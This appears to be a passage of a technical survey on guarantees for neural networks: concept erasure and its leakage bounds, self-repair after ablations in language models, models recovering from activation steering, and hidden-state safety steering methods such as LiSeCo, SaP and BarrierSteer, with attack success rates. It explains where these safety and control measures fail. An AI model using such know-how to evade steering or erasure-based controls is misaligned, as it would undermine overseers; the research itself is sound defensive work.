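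When a classifier has two labels, its decisions provably reveal no more about a concept such as gender than linear predictors can recover from the activations. The proof assumes that predictors of the concept may output only two probabilities, such as 0.9 and 0.1, so a predictor's loss depends only on how often it is right. Someone who sees only the label can guess gender in four ways: always male, always female, follow the label, or reverse it. Each of these is also a linear threshold rule on the activations, so if no such rule beats constant guessing by more than ε, no guess based on the label does either.

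This also limits how differently the classifier can treat the two groups. If the groups are equally large and the classifier says yes to shares a and b of them, guessing the group from the label is right with probability 1/2 + |a − b|/2. The shares therefore differ by at most 2ε. (Ravfogel and colleagues give the limit as 4ε because they add the differences for both labels.)

LEACE does not establish the premise of this theorem, because equal class means do not limit the accuracy of threshold rules. In the example with the product x₁x₂, the rule x₁ + x₂ > 1 holds for half of one class and none of the other, although the layer is linearly guarded.

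With more than two labels, the decisions can reveal the concept completely. A classifier with four labels can give them the scores x₁ + x₂, −x₁ + x₂, −x₁ − x₂ and x₁ − x₂. At the point (1, 1), these are 2, 0, −2 and 0, so the classifier chooses the first label. It chooses a different label at each of the other points. The first and third labels mean that the concept is 1, and the other two mean that it is −1. Each score is linear and has the same average for both values of the concept, but choosing the highest score is nonlinear.

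Ravfogel and colleagues extend this to any set of planes that divides the space into regions with one concept value each. They give each region its own label. A label's score is the sum of the signed distances to the planes, with signs chosen so that every term is positive inside the label's region. Inside that region, every other label's score has at least one negative term, so the region's own label has the highest score.

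Testing the accuracy of linear rules doesn't close this gap. If the concept is the colour of a square on a chessboard of 100 by 100 squares, no straight line can separate the colours with more than 51% accuracy, because the line crosses each row at most once and the colours alternate along the row. But a classifier with one label per square can find the square that contains a point x, and therefore its colour, by giving each label the score c·x − ‖c‖²/2, where c is the square's centre. This score is linear in x and is highest for the nearest centre. The final layer of a language model also assigns a linear score to each of its tens of thousands of tokens, so the choice of token could still reveal a concept that was erased just before that layer.

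Ravfogel and colleagues encoded short biographies with BERT, an older language model, and trained classifiers specifically to leak gender from the guarded activations. With four to eight labels, these classifiers leaked almost all of the gender information. Ordinary classifiers trained to distinguish two professions leaked far less, so training on another task does not automatically cause such leakage.

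### Bounds for every downstream classifier

A stronger certificate compares the full distributions, p and q, of the two groups' representations, not just their means. The total variation distance t is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q assign to the same set of representations.

No classifier's positive rates for the two groups can differ by more than t. A classifier says yes on some set S of representations, so its positive rates are p(S) and q(S), and by definition these differ by at most t. If the classifier instead says yes to each representation z with some probability g(z), the difference between the rates is

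Σ g(z)(p(z) − q(z)).

Since g(z) lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when g is 1 wherever p exceeds q and 0 elsewhere. The classifier then outputs yes on a fixed set, so the difference is again at most t.

The proof makes no assumption about the classifier, which may have any number of layers or be designed to discriminate. In the example with x₁x₂, the two classes have no points in common, so t is 1 and the bound correctly offers no protection. When t is 0, the representation is independent of the group.

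The difficulty is finding t. Two samples of high-dimensional vectors usually have no vector in common, so counting can't show how much the underlying distributions overlap. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, avoid this by limiting the encoder to a small number of outputs. A decision tree assigns each person to a cell, and everyone in a cell gets the same representation. For example:

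| Cell | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 20% | 40% |

Here t is 0.2. A classifier that says yes only in cell 1 reaches this limit, and no classifier can exceed it.

In practice the shares are estimates, so FARE uses Clopper–Pearson intervals for the mix of groups in each cell and adds an allowance for uncertainty about how common each cell is. The resulting bound holds with 95% confidence.

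On data about income and health, FARE's best accuracy was at most 1.5 percentage points below that of a classifier trained on the original data. Stronger fairness reduces accuracy further, especially when the protected attribute is correlated with the outcome. In one health example, a classifier was 79.3% accurate and its positive rates differed by 26.2 points between age groups, below the certified limit of 39.1. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 other classifiers on the same representation, half of them to discriminate as much as possible, and all stayed below that limit.

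The certified limit can be far above the measured difference. In tests that reused representations for five new medical predictions and kept the measured difference to at most 5 points, the certified limits ranged from 12 to 57 points. Another classifier trained on the same representation might discriminate much more, so this gap doesn't necessarily mean the proof is loose.

The guarantee also requires that decisions use only the certified representation. If a lender combines it with an applicant's postcode, the postcode may reveal the group and the bound no longer applies.

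### Erasure and people with the same label

Removing a difference between groups overall can leave or even create differences among people who should get the same decision. Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on a classifier that predicts professions from BERT's encodings of biographies. For each profession, they measured the gap between how often the classifier recognised male and female members. The root-mean-square gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after erasure, while accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. But retraining the classifier on the edited encodings raised accuracy to 78.1% and the root-mean-square gap to 0.158, even though the encodings still satisfied the guarantee.

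He and colleagues prove that linear erasure cannot avoid such a conflict when the concept and the task are associated. In their medical example, chest X-ray embeddings are used to diagnose a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase is whether the patient has a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. A collapsed lung is visible in about 88% of images with a tube and 11% of those without.

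Suppose that, among patients with the same diagnosis, a linear score for the diagnosis has the same average with and without a tube. If the average score is d higher for patients with a collapsed lung than for those without one, it is (0.88 − 0.11)d = 0.77d higher for patients with a tube than for those without one. Linear guardedness requires the difference between patients with and without a tube to be zero, so d must also be zero, and the score no longer separates the diagnoses on average. An edit that preserves a linear signal for the diagnosis must therefore leave some information about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

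On the X-rays, LEACE reduced the AUROC of a linear classifier for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731. An attacker could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis with an AUROC of 0.771. He and colleagues then equalised the means separately within each diagnosis. This raised the diagnostic AUROC to 0.865 with about the same leakage, but it allows the embedding to reveal whatever the diagnosis itself reveals about the tube.

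*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) presents a method that removes a concept while keeping the covariance between the activations and the task label. According to He and colleagues, the method doesn't avoid the conflict, because it still equalises the means over the whole population.

### What erasure did to language models

Researchers have also used erasure to find out which information a model relies on. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's activations and measured the effect on its word predictions. How well a probe could detect a property was not correlated with how much the predictions depended on it, so information can be present in a layer without affecting the output.

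Their method, INLP, repeatedly trains a linear classifier for the concept and deletes the directions the classifier uses. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions without fully erasing the concept, while LEACE removed 17. INLP affected BERT's predictions most at layer 6, but LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and the most at layer 11. The earlier result probably reflected damage to other information as well as the loss of part-of-speech information.

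Erasing a concept from one layer doesn't show that the model can work without it, because later layers may recover it from nonlinear traces or offset the removal. Belrose and colleagues therefore applied LEACE at every layer of several language models. They fitted the edits in order from first layer to last, since each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. The table shows the models' prediction loss in bits per byte of text. SAL is an older method that also guarantees linear guardedness in the form tested here.

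| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random directions removed | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Part of speech removed with LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.20 |
| Part of speech removed with SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.69 |
| Predictions from token frequencies alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 |

The random control shows that the models depended heavily on the directions LEACE removed. But LEACE and SAL satisfy the same guarantee and had very different effects, so the guarantee is little help in predicting how a model will behave after the edit. Pythia 12B even did worse with LEACE than a model that uses no context, which suggests that the edits damaged more than its part-of-speech information.

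Edits at every layer do not make the output independent of the concept either. A block can compute a nonlinear function such as |x₁ + x₂| and use the result before the next edit. Belrose and colleagues also placed each edit just after the normalisation step at the start of a block. In these models, the residual stream bypasses that step, so it can still carry the concept to the output layer.

### Nonlinear erasure and its limits

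Belrose and colleagues conjecture that it is intractable to hide a concept from all nonlinear predictors without destroying other information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. In the worst case, the activations could contain the concept in encrypted form, and an erasure method would have to find it without the key.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that a representation made fully independent of a concept A can keep at most H(X | A) of the information in the original representation X. This quantity is the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. The paper gives a method that reaches this limit when the groups, defined by the value of A, contain different representations but have the same set of probabilities. The method matches each representation in one group with an equally likely one in the other and gives both the same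 output. The theory assumes a finite set of representations, none of which occurs in more than one group. For real embeddings, the method has to estimate the probabilities from samples.

Reaching the limit doesn't guarantee a useful result. Suppose a representation records whether a person is a male nurse, a female nurse, a male engineer or a female engineer, and all four are equally common. Giving all nurses one output and all engineers another removes gender and keeps one bit, the maximum. Grouping male nurses with female engineers, and male engineers with female nurses, does the same, but then nobody can infer anything about a person's profession from the output unless they know the person's gender.

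In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) require the erased representation to be independent of the concept, and require that a decoder given both the erased representation and the concept can reconstruct the original. They prove that a representation meeting these two conditions keeps as much information as possible, but the mixed grouping of nurses and engineers also meets them, so the same problem can arise. A further assumption, which they need only for their result on steering, would exclude this grouping. It holds, for instance, if no two professions are equally common.

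Their theory also assumes that the information to be preserved is independent of the concept. Professions and gender are correlated in the biographies they test, so perfect erasure would have to remove some information about profession. Their method reduced a probe's accuracy at predicting gender from BERT encodings to about 56%, close to chance, while keeping 74% accuracy on professions. At a similar level of erasure, the two versions of the method from *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) kept 56% and 61% accuracy on professions. However, training only approximates the two conditions, and Simai and colleagues state that it isn't guaranteed to reach them.

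Among other recent methods, *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) projects the activations so that the groups' distributions match, while *MANCE* (Avitan and Goldberg, 2026) restricts the edits to the region that natural inputs occupy. *MANCE* reports the best results so far on nonlinear erasure, in tests across 119 settings and 13 language models.

Probes can show that erasure failed, but not that it succeeded. If a probe identifies the group with 60% accuracy, averaged equally over the two groups, then t is at least 0.2, and some downstream classifier can treat the groups at least that differently. A probe at 50% gives no upper limit on t, because a different probe might do better.

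## How later layers respond to a change in an earlier one

Erasing a concept from one layer changes the input to every later layer, and the effect on the output depends on how those layers respond. In language models, later components often offset part of the change, which is called self-repair. Whether this weakens a guarantee depends on which activations the guarantee covers.

### Which activations form a complete cut

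Each transformer block adds two things to the residual stream. Its attention layer reads the stream at the current token position and all earlier ones, and its MLP layer, a small network, processes each position separately. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the update as

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output.

The model then calculates its next-token prediction from the stream at the last position after the last block. Anyone who has the stream after block 10 at every position can therefore compute block 11, block 12 and so on up to the prediction, without seeing the text or any earlier activation. This is why these activations form a complete cut. Smaller sets of activations usually leave a way around:

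| Activations | Complete cut for the next token? | Way around them |
|---|---|---|
| Stream after one block, all positions | Yes | None |
| Stream after one block, last position only | Only if no attention layer follows | Later attention layers read the other positions |
| Output of one attention layer | No | The old stream, which the block adds back |
| One neuron or one direction | No | Everything else in the stream |

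With 4,096 numbers per position, a complete cut for a 1,000-token prompt contains about 4.1 million numbers, so it is tempting to certify a single component instead.

The cut is complete for only one pass through the model, because each new token enters below the certified layer. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so a new token doesn't change the vectors before it, and Reach has to be checked again only at the new position. If the guarantee for each token has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in a 500-token answer can be as high as 50%, and is about 39% if the failures are independent.

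### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Kevin Wang and colleagues found the first known case of self-repair in 2022, in the language model GPT-2 Small. The model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Each attention layer contains several heads, which read the text in parallel. Three heads late in the model copy the correct name to the output. Researchers check such a claim by ablation, which means deleting a component's output or replacing it with an uninformative value.

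Gong, Lu and colleagues (*Conditional Co-Ablation*, 2026) measured the effect on the margin between the two names' logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. Removing all three heads reduced the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues also held the backup heads at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57.

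McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a model with seven billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. When they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt, a later attention layer often contributed more to the leading token's logit, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and that Wang's team had suspected of causing self-repair.

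McGrath and colleagues also describe two simple systems in which removing a component has no effect on the output. In one, a later component always cancels the earlier one's effect, so removing the earlier one leaves nothing to cancel. In the other, the later component does nothing until the earlier one fails, then supplies what is missing. Checking only whether the output changed can't distinguish these systems.

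### Normalisation and opposing neurons

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several families of models on ordinary text. They compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's direct effect, which is what the head adds to that logit if every other component stays fixed. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 when the head is ablated, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair. Self-repair was incomplete on average, but it varied widely between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect.

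Normalisation accounts for part of the compensation when an attention head is removed. Before the model computes the logits, it divides the final residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division scales up everything that remains. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and its removal scales up the rest by 2%. The remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as a rough indication.

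Another part of self-repair comes from a few neurons that counteract the head. If the head adds x to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3x. These neurons differed from prompt to prompt. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

### Ablation as a dose

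Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that later components oppose an earlier component's signal even before anyone damages the model. Deleting a component shows only what happens with and without its signal, so they varied the signal in steps and measured how later components responded.

Ahmad and colleagues studied four models with seven to nine billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model judged whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact asserted, and the researchers measured the margin between the logits of the right and wrong answers. In each model, giving one or two neurons, which they call the core, the values they had on the opposite statement removed 53% to 57% of the margin.

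The dose scale expresses any value of a core neuron relative to such a pair. If the neuron's activation is a on the statement under test and a′ on its partner, the midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and the contrast is Δ = a′ − a. Setting the neuron to a value v then gives the dose

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

The dose is 1 at the neuron's normal value, 0 at the midpoint, where the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements, and −1 at the partner's value. Suppose the activation is 3 on the statement under test and 1 on its partner. The midpoint is then 2, and setting the neuron to 0 gives a dose of −2. Deleting this neuron therefore removes its signal and also pushes the activation past the value for the opposite answer. Replacing the neuron's value with its average over a balanced set of statements gave a dose of about 0 overall, but doses for individual pairs were as large as 5.1 in either direction.

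Ahmad and colleagues measure how a later component responds to a change in an earlier one by nesting one intervention inside another. They call each component a direction, which can be a single neuron or a particular combination of activations.

1. They set the core to dose λ for the statement under test.
2. They run the partner statement with its core equally far from the midpoint on the other side, and record the later direction's activation.
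3. They insert that activation into the first run and measure how far the margin falls. This fall is the direction's contribution, E.

E is positive when the direction supports the right answer at that dose and negative when the direction opposes it. Both margins in step 3 come from runs with the core at the same dose, so the core's own effect cancels out. E is a total effect because it includes everything the direction changes in later layers.

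They found that E follows an approximately straight line,

E = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the core. The slope γ is the direction's coupling to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a negative γ a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens, and one with a positive γ a relay. For one neuron in the Qwen model, own is −1.79 and γ is −1.16. The line gives contributions of −2.95 at a dose of 1, −1.79 at 0 and −0.63 at −1. Over this range of doses, the neuron opposes the right answer, but less so as the core's signal weakens, so an ablation study would record that change as self-repair.

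The core could affect 81 of the selected directions. Of these, 68 had a coupling reliably different from zero; 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This ratio applies only to the selected directions, whose weights make words related to truth and falsity more or less likely.

### How well the line fits

Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to the responses at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the responses at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance in the new measurements, depending on the model, and the median error was about 9% of a direction's range.

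But the new doses lay between the fitted ones, so any smooth curve would have predicted the responses reasonably well. A quadratic curve through the same three points had less than a sixth of the line's squared error, measured relative to the uncertainty of the data. The count of 68 doesn't show that the responses are linear, because the test was only for a nonzero slope. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses leveled off, and only ten of the 68 directions kept following their lines. The law is a good approximation for doses between −1 and 1, but not outside that range.

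These results are also averages over roughly 500 pairs of statements. If a component switched on abruptly, but at a different dose for each pair, its average response could still look like a smooth line. The fit alone therefore doesn't show that the response is gradual on each prompt, which a guarantee for individual prompts would require.

Two further results support the claim that the couplings come from the model rather than the experiment. Directions whose input weights align more closely with the core's output weights tend to have larger couplings, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82, although the weights don't predict whether a direction is a counterweight or a relay. For three of the strongest responses, Ahmad and colleagues calculated that normalisation could explain at most 4.5% of the change. They caution that this calculation does not apply to deletion, which is more likely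 to shrink the stream.

They then returned to GPT-2 Small and the task with the two names, treating two of the name-copying heads as the core. Of the ten later heads in the known circuit that this core could affect, seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Earlier researchers had labelled five of them as backups. The largest coupling was −0.89, for a head already known to suppress the name that the model is about to predict, and the next largest was −0.13.

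### Standing opposition and dormant backups

Suppose a signal of strength s adds 1.0 × s to the output directly, and later components that read it subtract 0.4 × s in total, for a net contribution of 0.6s. Removing a signal of strength 1 lowers the output by only 0.6, because the subtraction ends along with the signal. An engineer who knew only the direct gain of 1.0 would expect a drop of 1.0 and wrongly conclude that something in the network had switched on to repair the other 0.4.

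A backup can produce the same drop. The table compares the counterweight with a component that adds 0.4 only when s falls below 0.25.

| Signal s | Output with a counterweight | Output with a dormant backup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

Removing the signal lowers the output by 0.6 in both systems. Halving it lowers the output by 0.3 in the system with the counterweight and by 0.5 in the system with the backup, so a partial reduction distinguishes them.

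An engineer can detect a counterweight's coupling from small changes in the signal while the system is working normally, but can't detect a fully dormant backup this way. Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same effect on the output when removed, and the same derivative, as long as the main component is working. Any score based only on these three measurements will then be the same for both.

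Their own method compares the effect of removing each head before and after the main heads have been removed. In GPT-2 Small, it ranked a documented backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model.

The two papers are compatible. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small already contributed 0.57 to the margin before any ablation, so as a group they were not fully dormant, and a component can have a negative coupling while supporting the right answer overall. Ahmad and colleagues show that a lot of apparent self-repair can come from couplings that are always present, but they say their results don't rule out components that activate only after an ablation.

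In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) worked out how much each source contributes to the recovery. They removed ten heads that retrieve the correct name in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, and later layers restored 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.32 came from heads that had been suppressing the right answer and now suppressed it less, and about 0.14 came from normalisation. The other 0.51 was the net response of all remaining components, which could include both counterweights and dormant backups.

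The amount of repair also depends on model size. Gupta and colleagues compared models from the Pythia family after removing attention heads with a combined direct contribution of 0.5 logits. The model with 410 million parameters restored 0.55, slightly more than it had lost, while the one with 12 billion restored only about 0.12, so an engineer can't measure self-repair in a small model and assume the same amount in a large one. Individual heads' responses can still be important when the net response is small. In a test with somewhat greater damage, the attention heads in the 12-billion-parameter model restored only 0.07 logits overall, but preventing selected heads from responding increased the loss by about 0.30.

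### How couplings could enter a certificate

If later layers always oppose the change, a proof can in principle use that to get a tighter bound. Suppose someone has proved that the signal stays within 0.5 of its normal value. If the direct gain is 1.0 and the opposing coupling is −0.4, the output moves by at most (1.0 − 0.4) × 0.5 = 0.3. A bound that ignores signs, such as a product of Lipschitz constants, adds the magnitudes and gives (1.0 + 0.4) × 0.5 = 0.7.

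The proof would need limits on the coupling, not just an estimate. If the coupling is known only to lie between −0.3 and −0.5, and all other effects together move the output by at most 0.05, the bound becomes 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.4, which is still much better than 0.7.

The measurements by Ahmad and colleagues don't yet provide these limits, because they are averages over prompts and cover selected directions at a single answer position. The couplings also can't simply be added up, because if one counterweight acts partly through another, both measurements include the shared part. Finally, E compares a statement with its opposite, which are two units of dose apart. If the law holds exactly, changing the dose by one unit for a single statement moves the output through that direction by only γ/2.

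### Models that recover while being steered

Later computation can also counteract a change over many tokens. Activation steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream while a model writes, usually to change its topic or behaviour. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied steering with vectors unrelated to the question the model was answering.

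Researchers chose steering vectors with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, each of which often corresponds to a recognisable concept. They then asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain everyday and technical topics while they boosted an unrelated feature at every token. When they asked how to calculate a probability and boosted a feature for body positions, the model began to write about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. Another language model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75, though the second still contained an irrelevant reference to Snell's law of optics.

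The model explicitly restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and in 3.8% of answers the last attempt was better than the first. Four smaller models recovered in fewer than 1% of answers. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. These figures exclude answers that drifted back to the topic without an explicit restart. Adding an instruction to stop and return to the topic raised the larger model's recovery rate to 14.8%.

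McKenzie and colleagues compared the model's activations on correctly matched questions and answers with those on shuffled pairs, and identified 26 features that might be involved in recovery. Setting these features to zero reduced restarts by 25% (from 7.4% to 5.5%) and successful recoveries by 27% (from 3.8% to 2.8%). Removing random features with similar activity did not reduce recovery. On 20 new questions, removing the 26 features reduced recovery by 30% to 45%. The features are a mixed group, and some are more active on matched answers than on mismatched ones, so McKenzie and colleagues don't claim to have found a dedicated monitoring circuit.

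Another control shows that reading off-topic text is enough to make the model restart its answer, without detecting steering inside its activations. McKenzie and colleagues gave the same model, unsteered, the beginning of a steered answer. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matched comparison. About 95% of the unsteered model's restarts succeeded.

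McKenzie and colleagues also asked why the model stays on topic after a correction, while the steering continues. Steered answers with no on-topic text to build on scored 8.7 for relevance. When the model was first given on-topic text as long as the corrected passage, its steered continuation scored 30.4. The model's own text after a correction scored 54.5. On-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. They suggest that internal mechanisms or the particular wording of the correction may explain the rest. Selection could also contribute, because all 447 corrected answers were successful recoveries, while the comparison texts were not selected for success.

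Self-repair after an ablation happens within a single forward pass, but these restarts work through generated text. The off-topic words re-enter the model below the steered layer and affect everything it computes next. A guarantee about one steered token is therefore weak evidence about the topic of the whole answer. This also matters for methods that steer hidden states to keep a model safe. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the model cannot distinguish helpful steering from harmful steering.

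### Which certificates self-repair threatens

Self-repair most threatens a guarantee based on one component's direct effect. Suppose outputs above 1 are unsafe, the current output is 1.5, and one head directly contributes 0.6 of it. Judging by the direct effect alone, removing the head would lower the output to 0.9, which is safe. But if later layers restore 70% of the loss, as in the middle layers of the model that McGrath and colleagues studied, the output falls by only 0.18, to 1.32, which is still unsafe. If they restore more than 100%, as in the smallest Pythia model, removing the head raises the output above 1.5.

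A certificate for a complete cut doesn't have this weakness if the proof covers the real later layers. Those layers include any backup heads, counterweights and normalisation, so the proof already accounts for their responses, even that of a fully dormant backup. A sound verifier works from the weights and covers every point in the certified set, so the impossibility result of Gong and colleagues, which concerns measurements of an intact model, doesn't apply to it.

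| What the certificate establishes | Effect of self-repair |
|---|---|
| The output is safe for every point in a region of a complete cut | None, because the proof includes the later layers' responses |
| A layer has a certain property, such as linear guardedness after LEACE | The property still holds, but the output may change less than expected |
| Removing a component lowers the output by its direct effect | The conclusion can be false |

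Editing the network can still invalidate the complete-cut certificate. An edit below the cut can move activations out of the certified set, so that Reach fails. An edit above it changes the downstream map, so the proof no longer applies to the network. For guarantees based on counting failures, self-repair is a problem only if engineers edit the model after testing it. If they test the edited model, the count already reflects whatever the later layers restored.

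## Steering a language model's hidden states into a safe set

The software that runs a language model can overwrite a hidden state directly, because it is a list of numbers in memory, whereas a controller can only change a cart's position by pushing it. Several recent methods use this direct access to enforce safety while a model writes. They learn which hidden states go with harmful text, and when the model produces one, they move it towards the states that count as safe.

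Such an edit can make Reach true by construction for the vector it changes. For the text to be harmless, Meaning and Cut must also hold. Methods that model how the state moves from token to token also need Fidelity, so they depend on all four premises.

### One linear boundary

In *LiSeCo*, Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) start with an existing classifier that scores text, for example from 0 for harmless to 1 for toxic. They run 24,000 scored texts through a language model and train a linear probe at each layer to predict the score from the vector x at the last token. The prediction is σ(w·x), where w is learned and σ is the sigmoid function.

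While the model writes, the method adds an edit θ to the current token's vector so that the probe's score stays between two chosen limits:

p_min ≤ σ(w·(x + θ)) ≤ p_max.

It chooses the shortest edit that satisfies this constraint. If the score is already within the limits, θ is zero. If the score is too high, the edit is

θ = (ln(p_max/(1 − p_max)) − w·x) · w/‖w‖².

The logarithm converts the limit into a raw score (about −4.6 for a limit of 1%), and the edit moves x to the nearest point with that score. Cheng and Amo Alonso repeat the edit at every layer after the eighth, for every new token.

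The guarantee covers only the probe's score for the edited vector. The formula sets that score directly, so the guarantee holds even if the probe is inaccurate. On held-out texts, the probes were about 90% accurate for toxicity and 80% for sentiment.

They also give a condition under which the guarantee would extend to the text. For every possible vector at the layer, the probe's score must equal the outside classifier's score for whatever the remaining layers produce from that vector. They say that assumptions this strong rarely hold. The condition combines the premises that the probe agrees with the classifier (Meaning) and that the text depends on that one vector alone (Cut). A weaker condition would be enough for safety, namely that the text's true score never exceeds p_max while the probe's score is within the limit, but that too would require a proof about all the remaining layers.

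In tests, tightening the limit steadily reduced the share of toxic or negative text, but even extreme limits didn't eliminate it. The method worked better for making models continue English prompts in Spanish. The table shows the average probability that the continuation was Spanish, according to a separate language classifier.

| Prompts | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
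| Similar to the probe's training data | 0.987 | 0.988 | 0.913 |
| Poems | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.816 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.607 |
| Computer code | 0.889 | 0.931 | 0.287 |

On the unfamiliar prompts, Gemma often wrote in French, Portuguese or another Romance language. The probe was trained only to tell English from Spanish, so a French continuation may well have passed, in which case Reach held and Meaning failed. Even on familiar prompts, Gemma usually took several tokens to switch language. The English prompt may have contributed to the delay, since later layers could still attend to it at positions the method doesn't edit.

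### A polytope of safe states

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, use many boundaries instead of one. Their method, SaP (short for Safety Polytope), passes a hidden state through a small learned layer that produces a sparse list of features f. It then checks K linear conditions,

φ_k·f ≤ ξ_k for k = 1, …, K.

The points that satisfy all the constraints form a polytope, a region with flat sides. Training pushes the features of safe texts inside the polytope and those of unsafe texts outside it. According to *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), SaP learns these boundaries without changing the language model's weights.

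When a state falls outside the polytope, SaP looks for the closest hidden state that meets the conditions. It has no formula for this, so it takes a limited number of gradient steps and uses the result. The edited state may still be outside the polytope, so SaP lacks even LiSeCo's guarantee about the latent space.

SaP reduced the average rate of harmful responses across nine kinds of attack from 12.9% to 0.3% on Llama2-7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% on Ministral-8B and from 27.6% to 11.8% on Qwen2-1.5B. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, hardly changed. But under many attacks, Ministral's steered answers could become incoherent, and an incoherent answer counts as a successful defence. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a rigorous theory of the method.

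One comparison suggests that a more accurate classifier isn't necessarily better for steering. An ordinary neural network classified Llama's hidden states with 97% accuracy, compared with 91% for the polytope, yet steering with the network gave a weaker defence. Accuracy was measured on states produced by real text, whereas steering depends on how the classifier behaves on states that steering has already changed.

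### Classifiers as barriers

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) introduces BarrierSteer, a method that replaces SaP's flat boundaries with curved ones and SaP's search with a formula. It treats safety classifiers as barrier functions, whose values are non-negative on a safe set and may fall only at a limited rate.

Each barrier b_k (there are four by default) is a small neural network that turns the hidden state at layer 20 into one number. The training loss penalises a safe state if any barrier is negative there, and an unsafe state unless at least one barrier is below a small negative margin. An automatic classifier labels each complete response safe or unsafe, and every token's hidden state gets the label of its response. The harmless opening words of a harmful answer therefore count as unsafe, which may help the barriers react early but makes it less clear what they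 measure. The training set for Ministral contained 2.75 million states, 54% of them labelled unsafe.

This loss doesn't account for movement. For a robot, proving that a function is a barrier means showing that the motors can always keep the function's value from falling too fast. In BarrierSteer the control can be any vector, so any smooth classifier qualifies as a barrier as long as its gradient isn't zero where its value is negative. Calling the classifier a barrier gives the method a rule for correcting states, but it isn't evidence that states with non-negative values lead to safe text.

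The method merges the K barriers into one:

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln( Σ exp(−κ·b_k(h)) ).

B is always slightly below the smallest b_k, so if B is non-negative, every b_k is too. With four barriers and κ = 100, B is at most 0.014 below the smallest b_k.

The remaining ingredient is a model of how the state moves. If h_t is the hidden state at the current token and h_{t−1} the one before, BarrierSteer takes u₀ = h_t − h_{t−1} as the velocity and assumes that it can replace u₀ with any other velocity u. When B(h_t) is negative, it chooses the u closest to u₀ that satisfies the barrier condition

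g·u + αB(h_t) ≥ 0,

where g is the gradient of B at h_t and α is the barrier rate. The solution is

u = u₀ + max(0, −g·u₀ − αB(h_t)) · g/‖g‖²,

and the model continues from h_{t−1} + u instead of h_t.

### A correction in two dimensions

Suppose the hidden state has two coordinates, x and y, the barrier is B = 2 − x − y, and α is 0.1. The previous state is (0.5, 0.5), where B is 1, and the model now produces (2, 1), where B is −1.

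1. The velocity u₀ is (1.5, 0.5), and the gradient g is (−1, −1).
2. The condition requires g·u to be at least 0.1, but g·u₀ is −2. The shortfall is 2.1.
3. Dividing by ‖g‖² = 2 gives 1.05, so the correction is 1.05 × (−1, −1) = (−1.05, −1.05).
4. The new velocity is (0.45, −0.55), and the corrected state is (0.95, −0.05), where B is 1.1.

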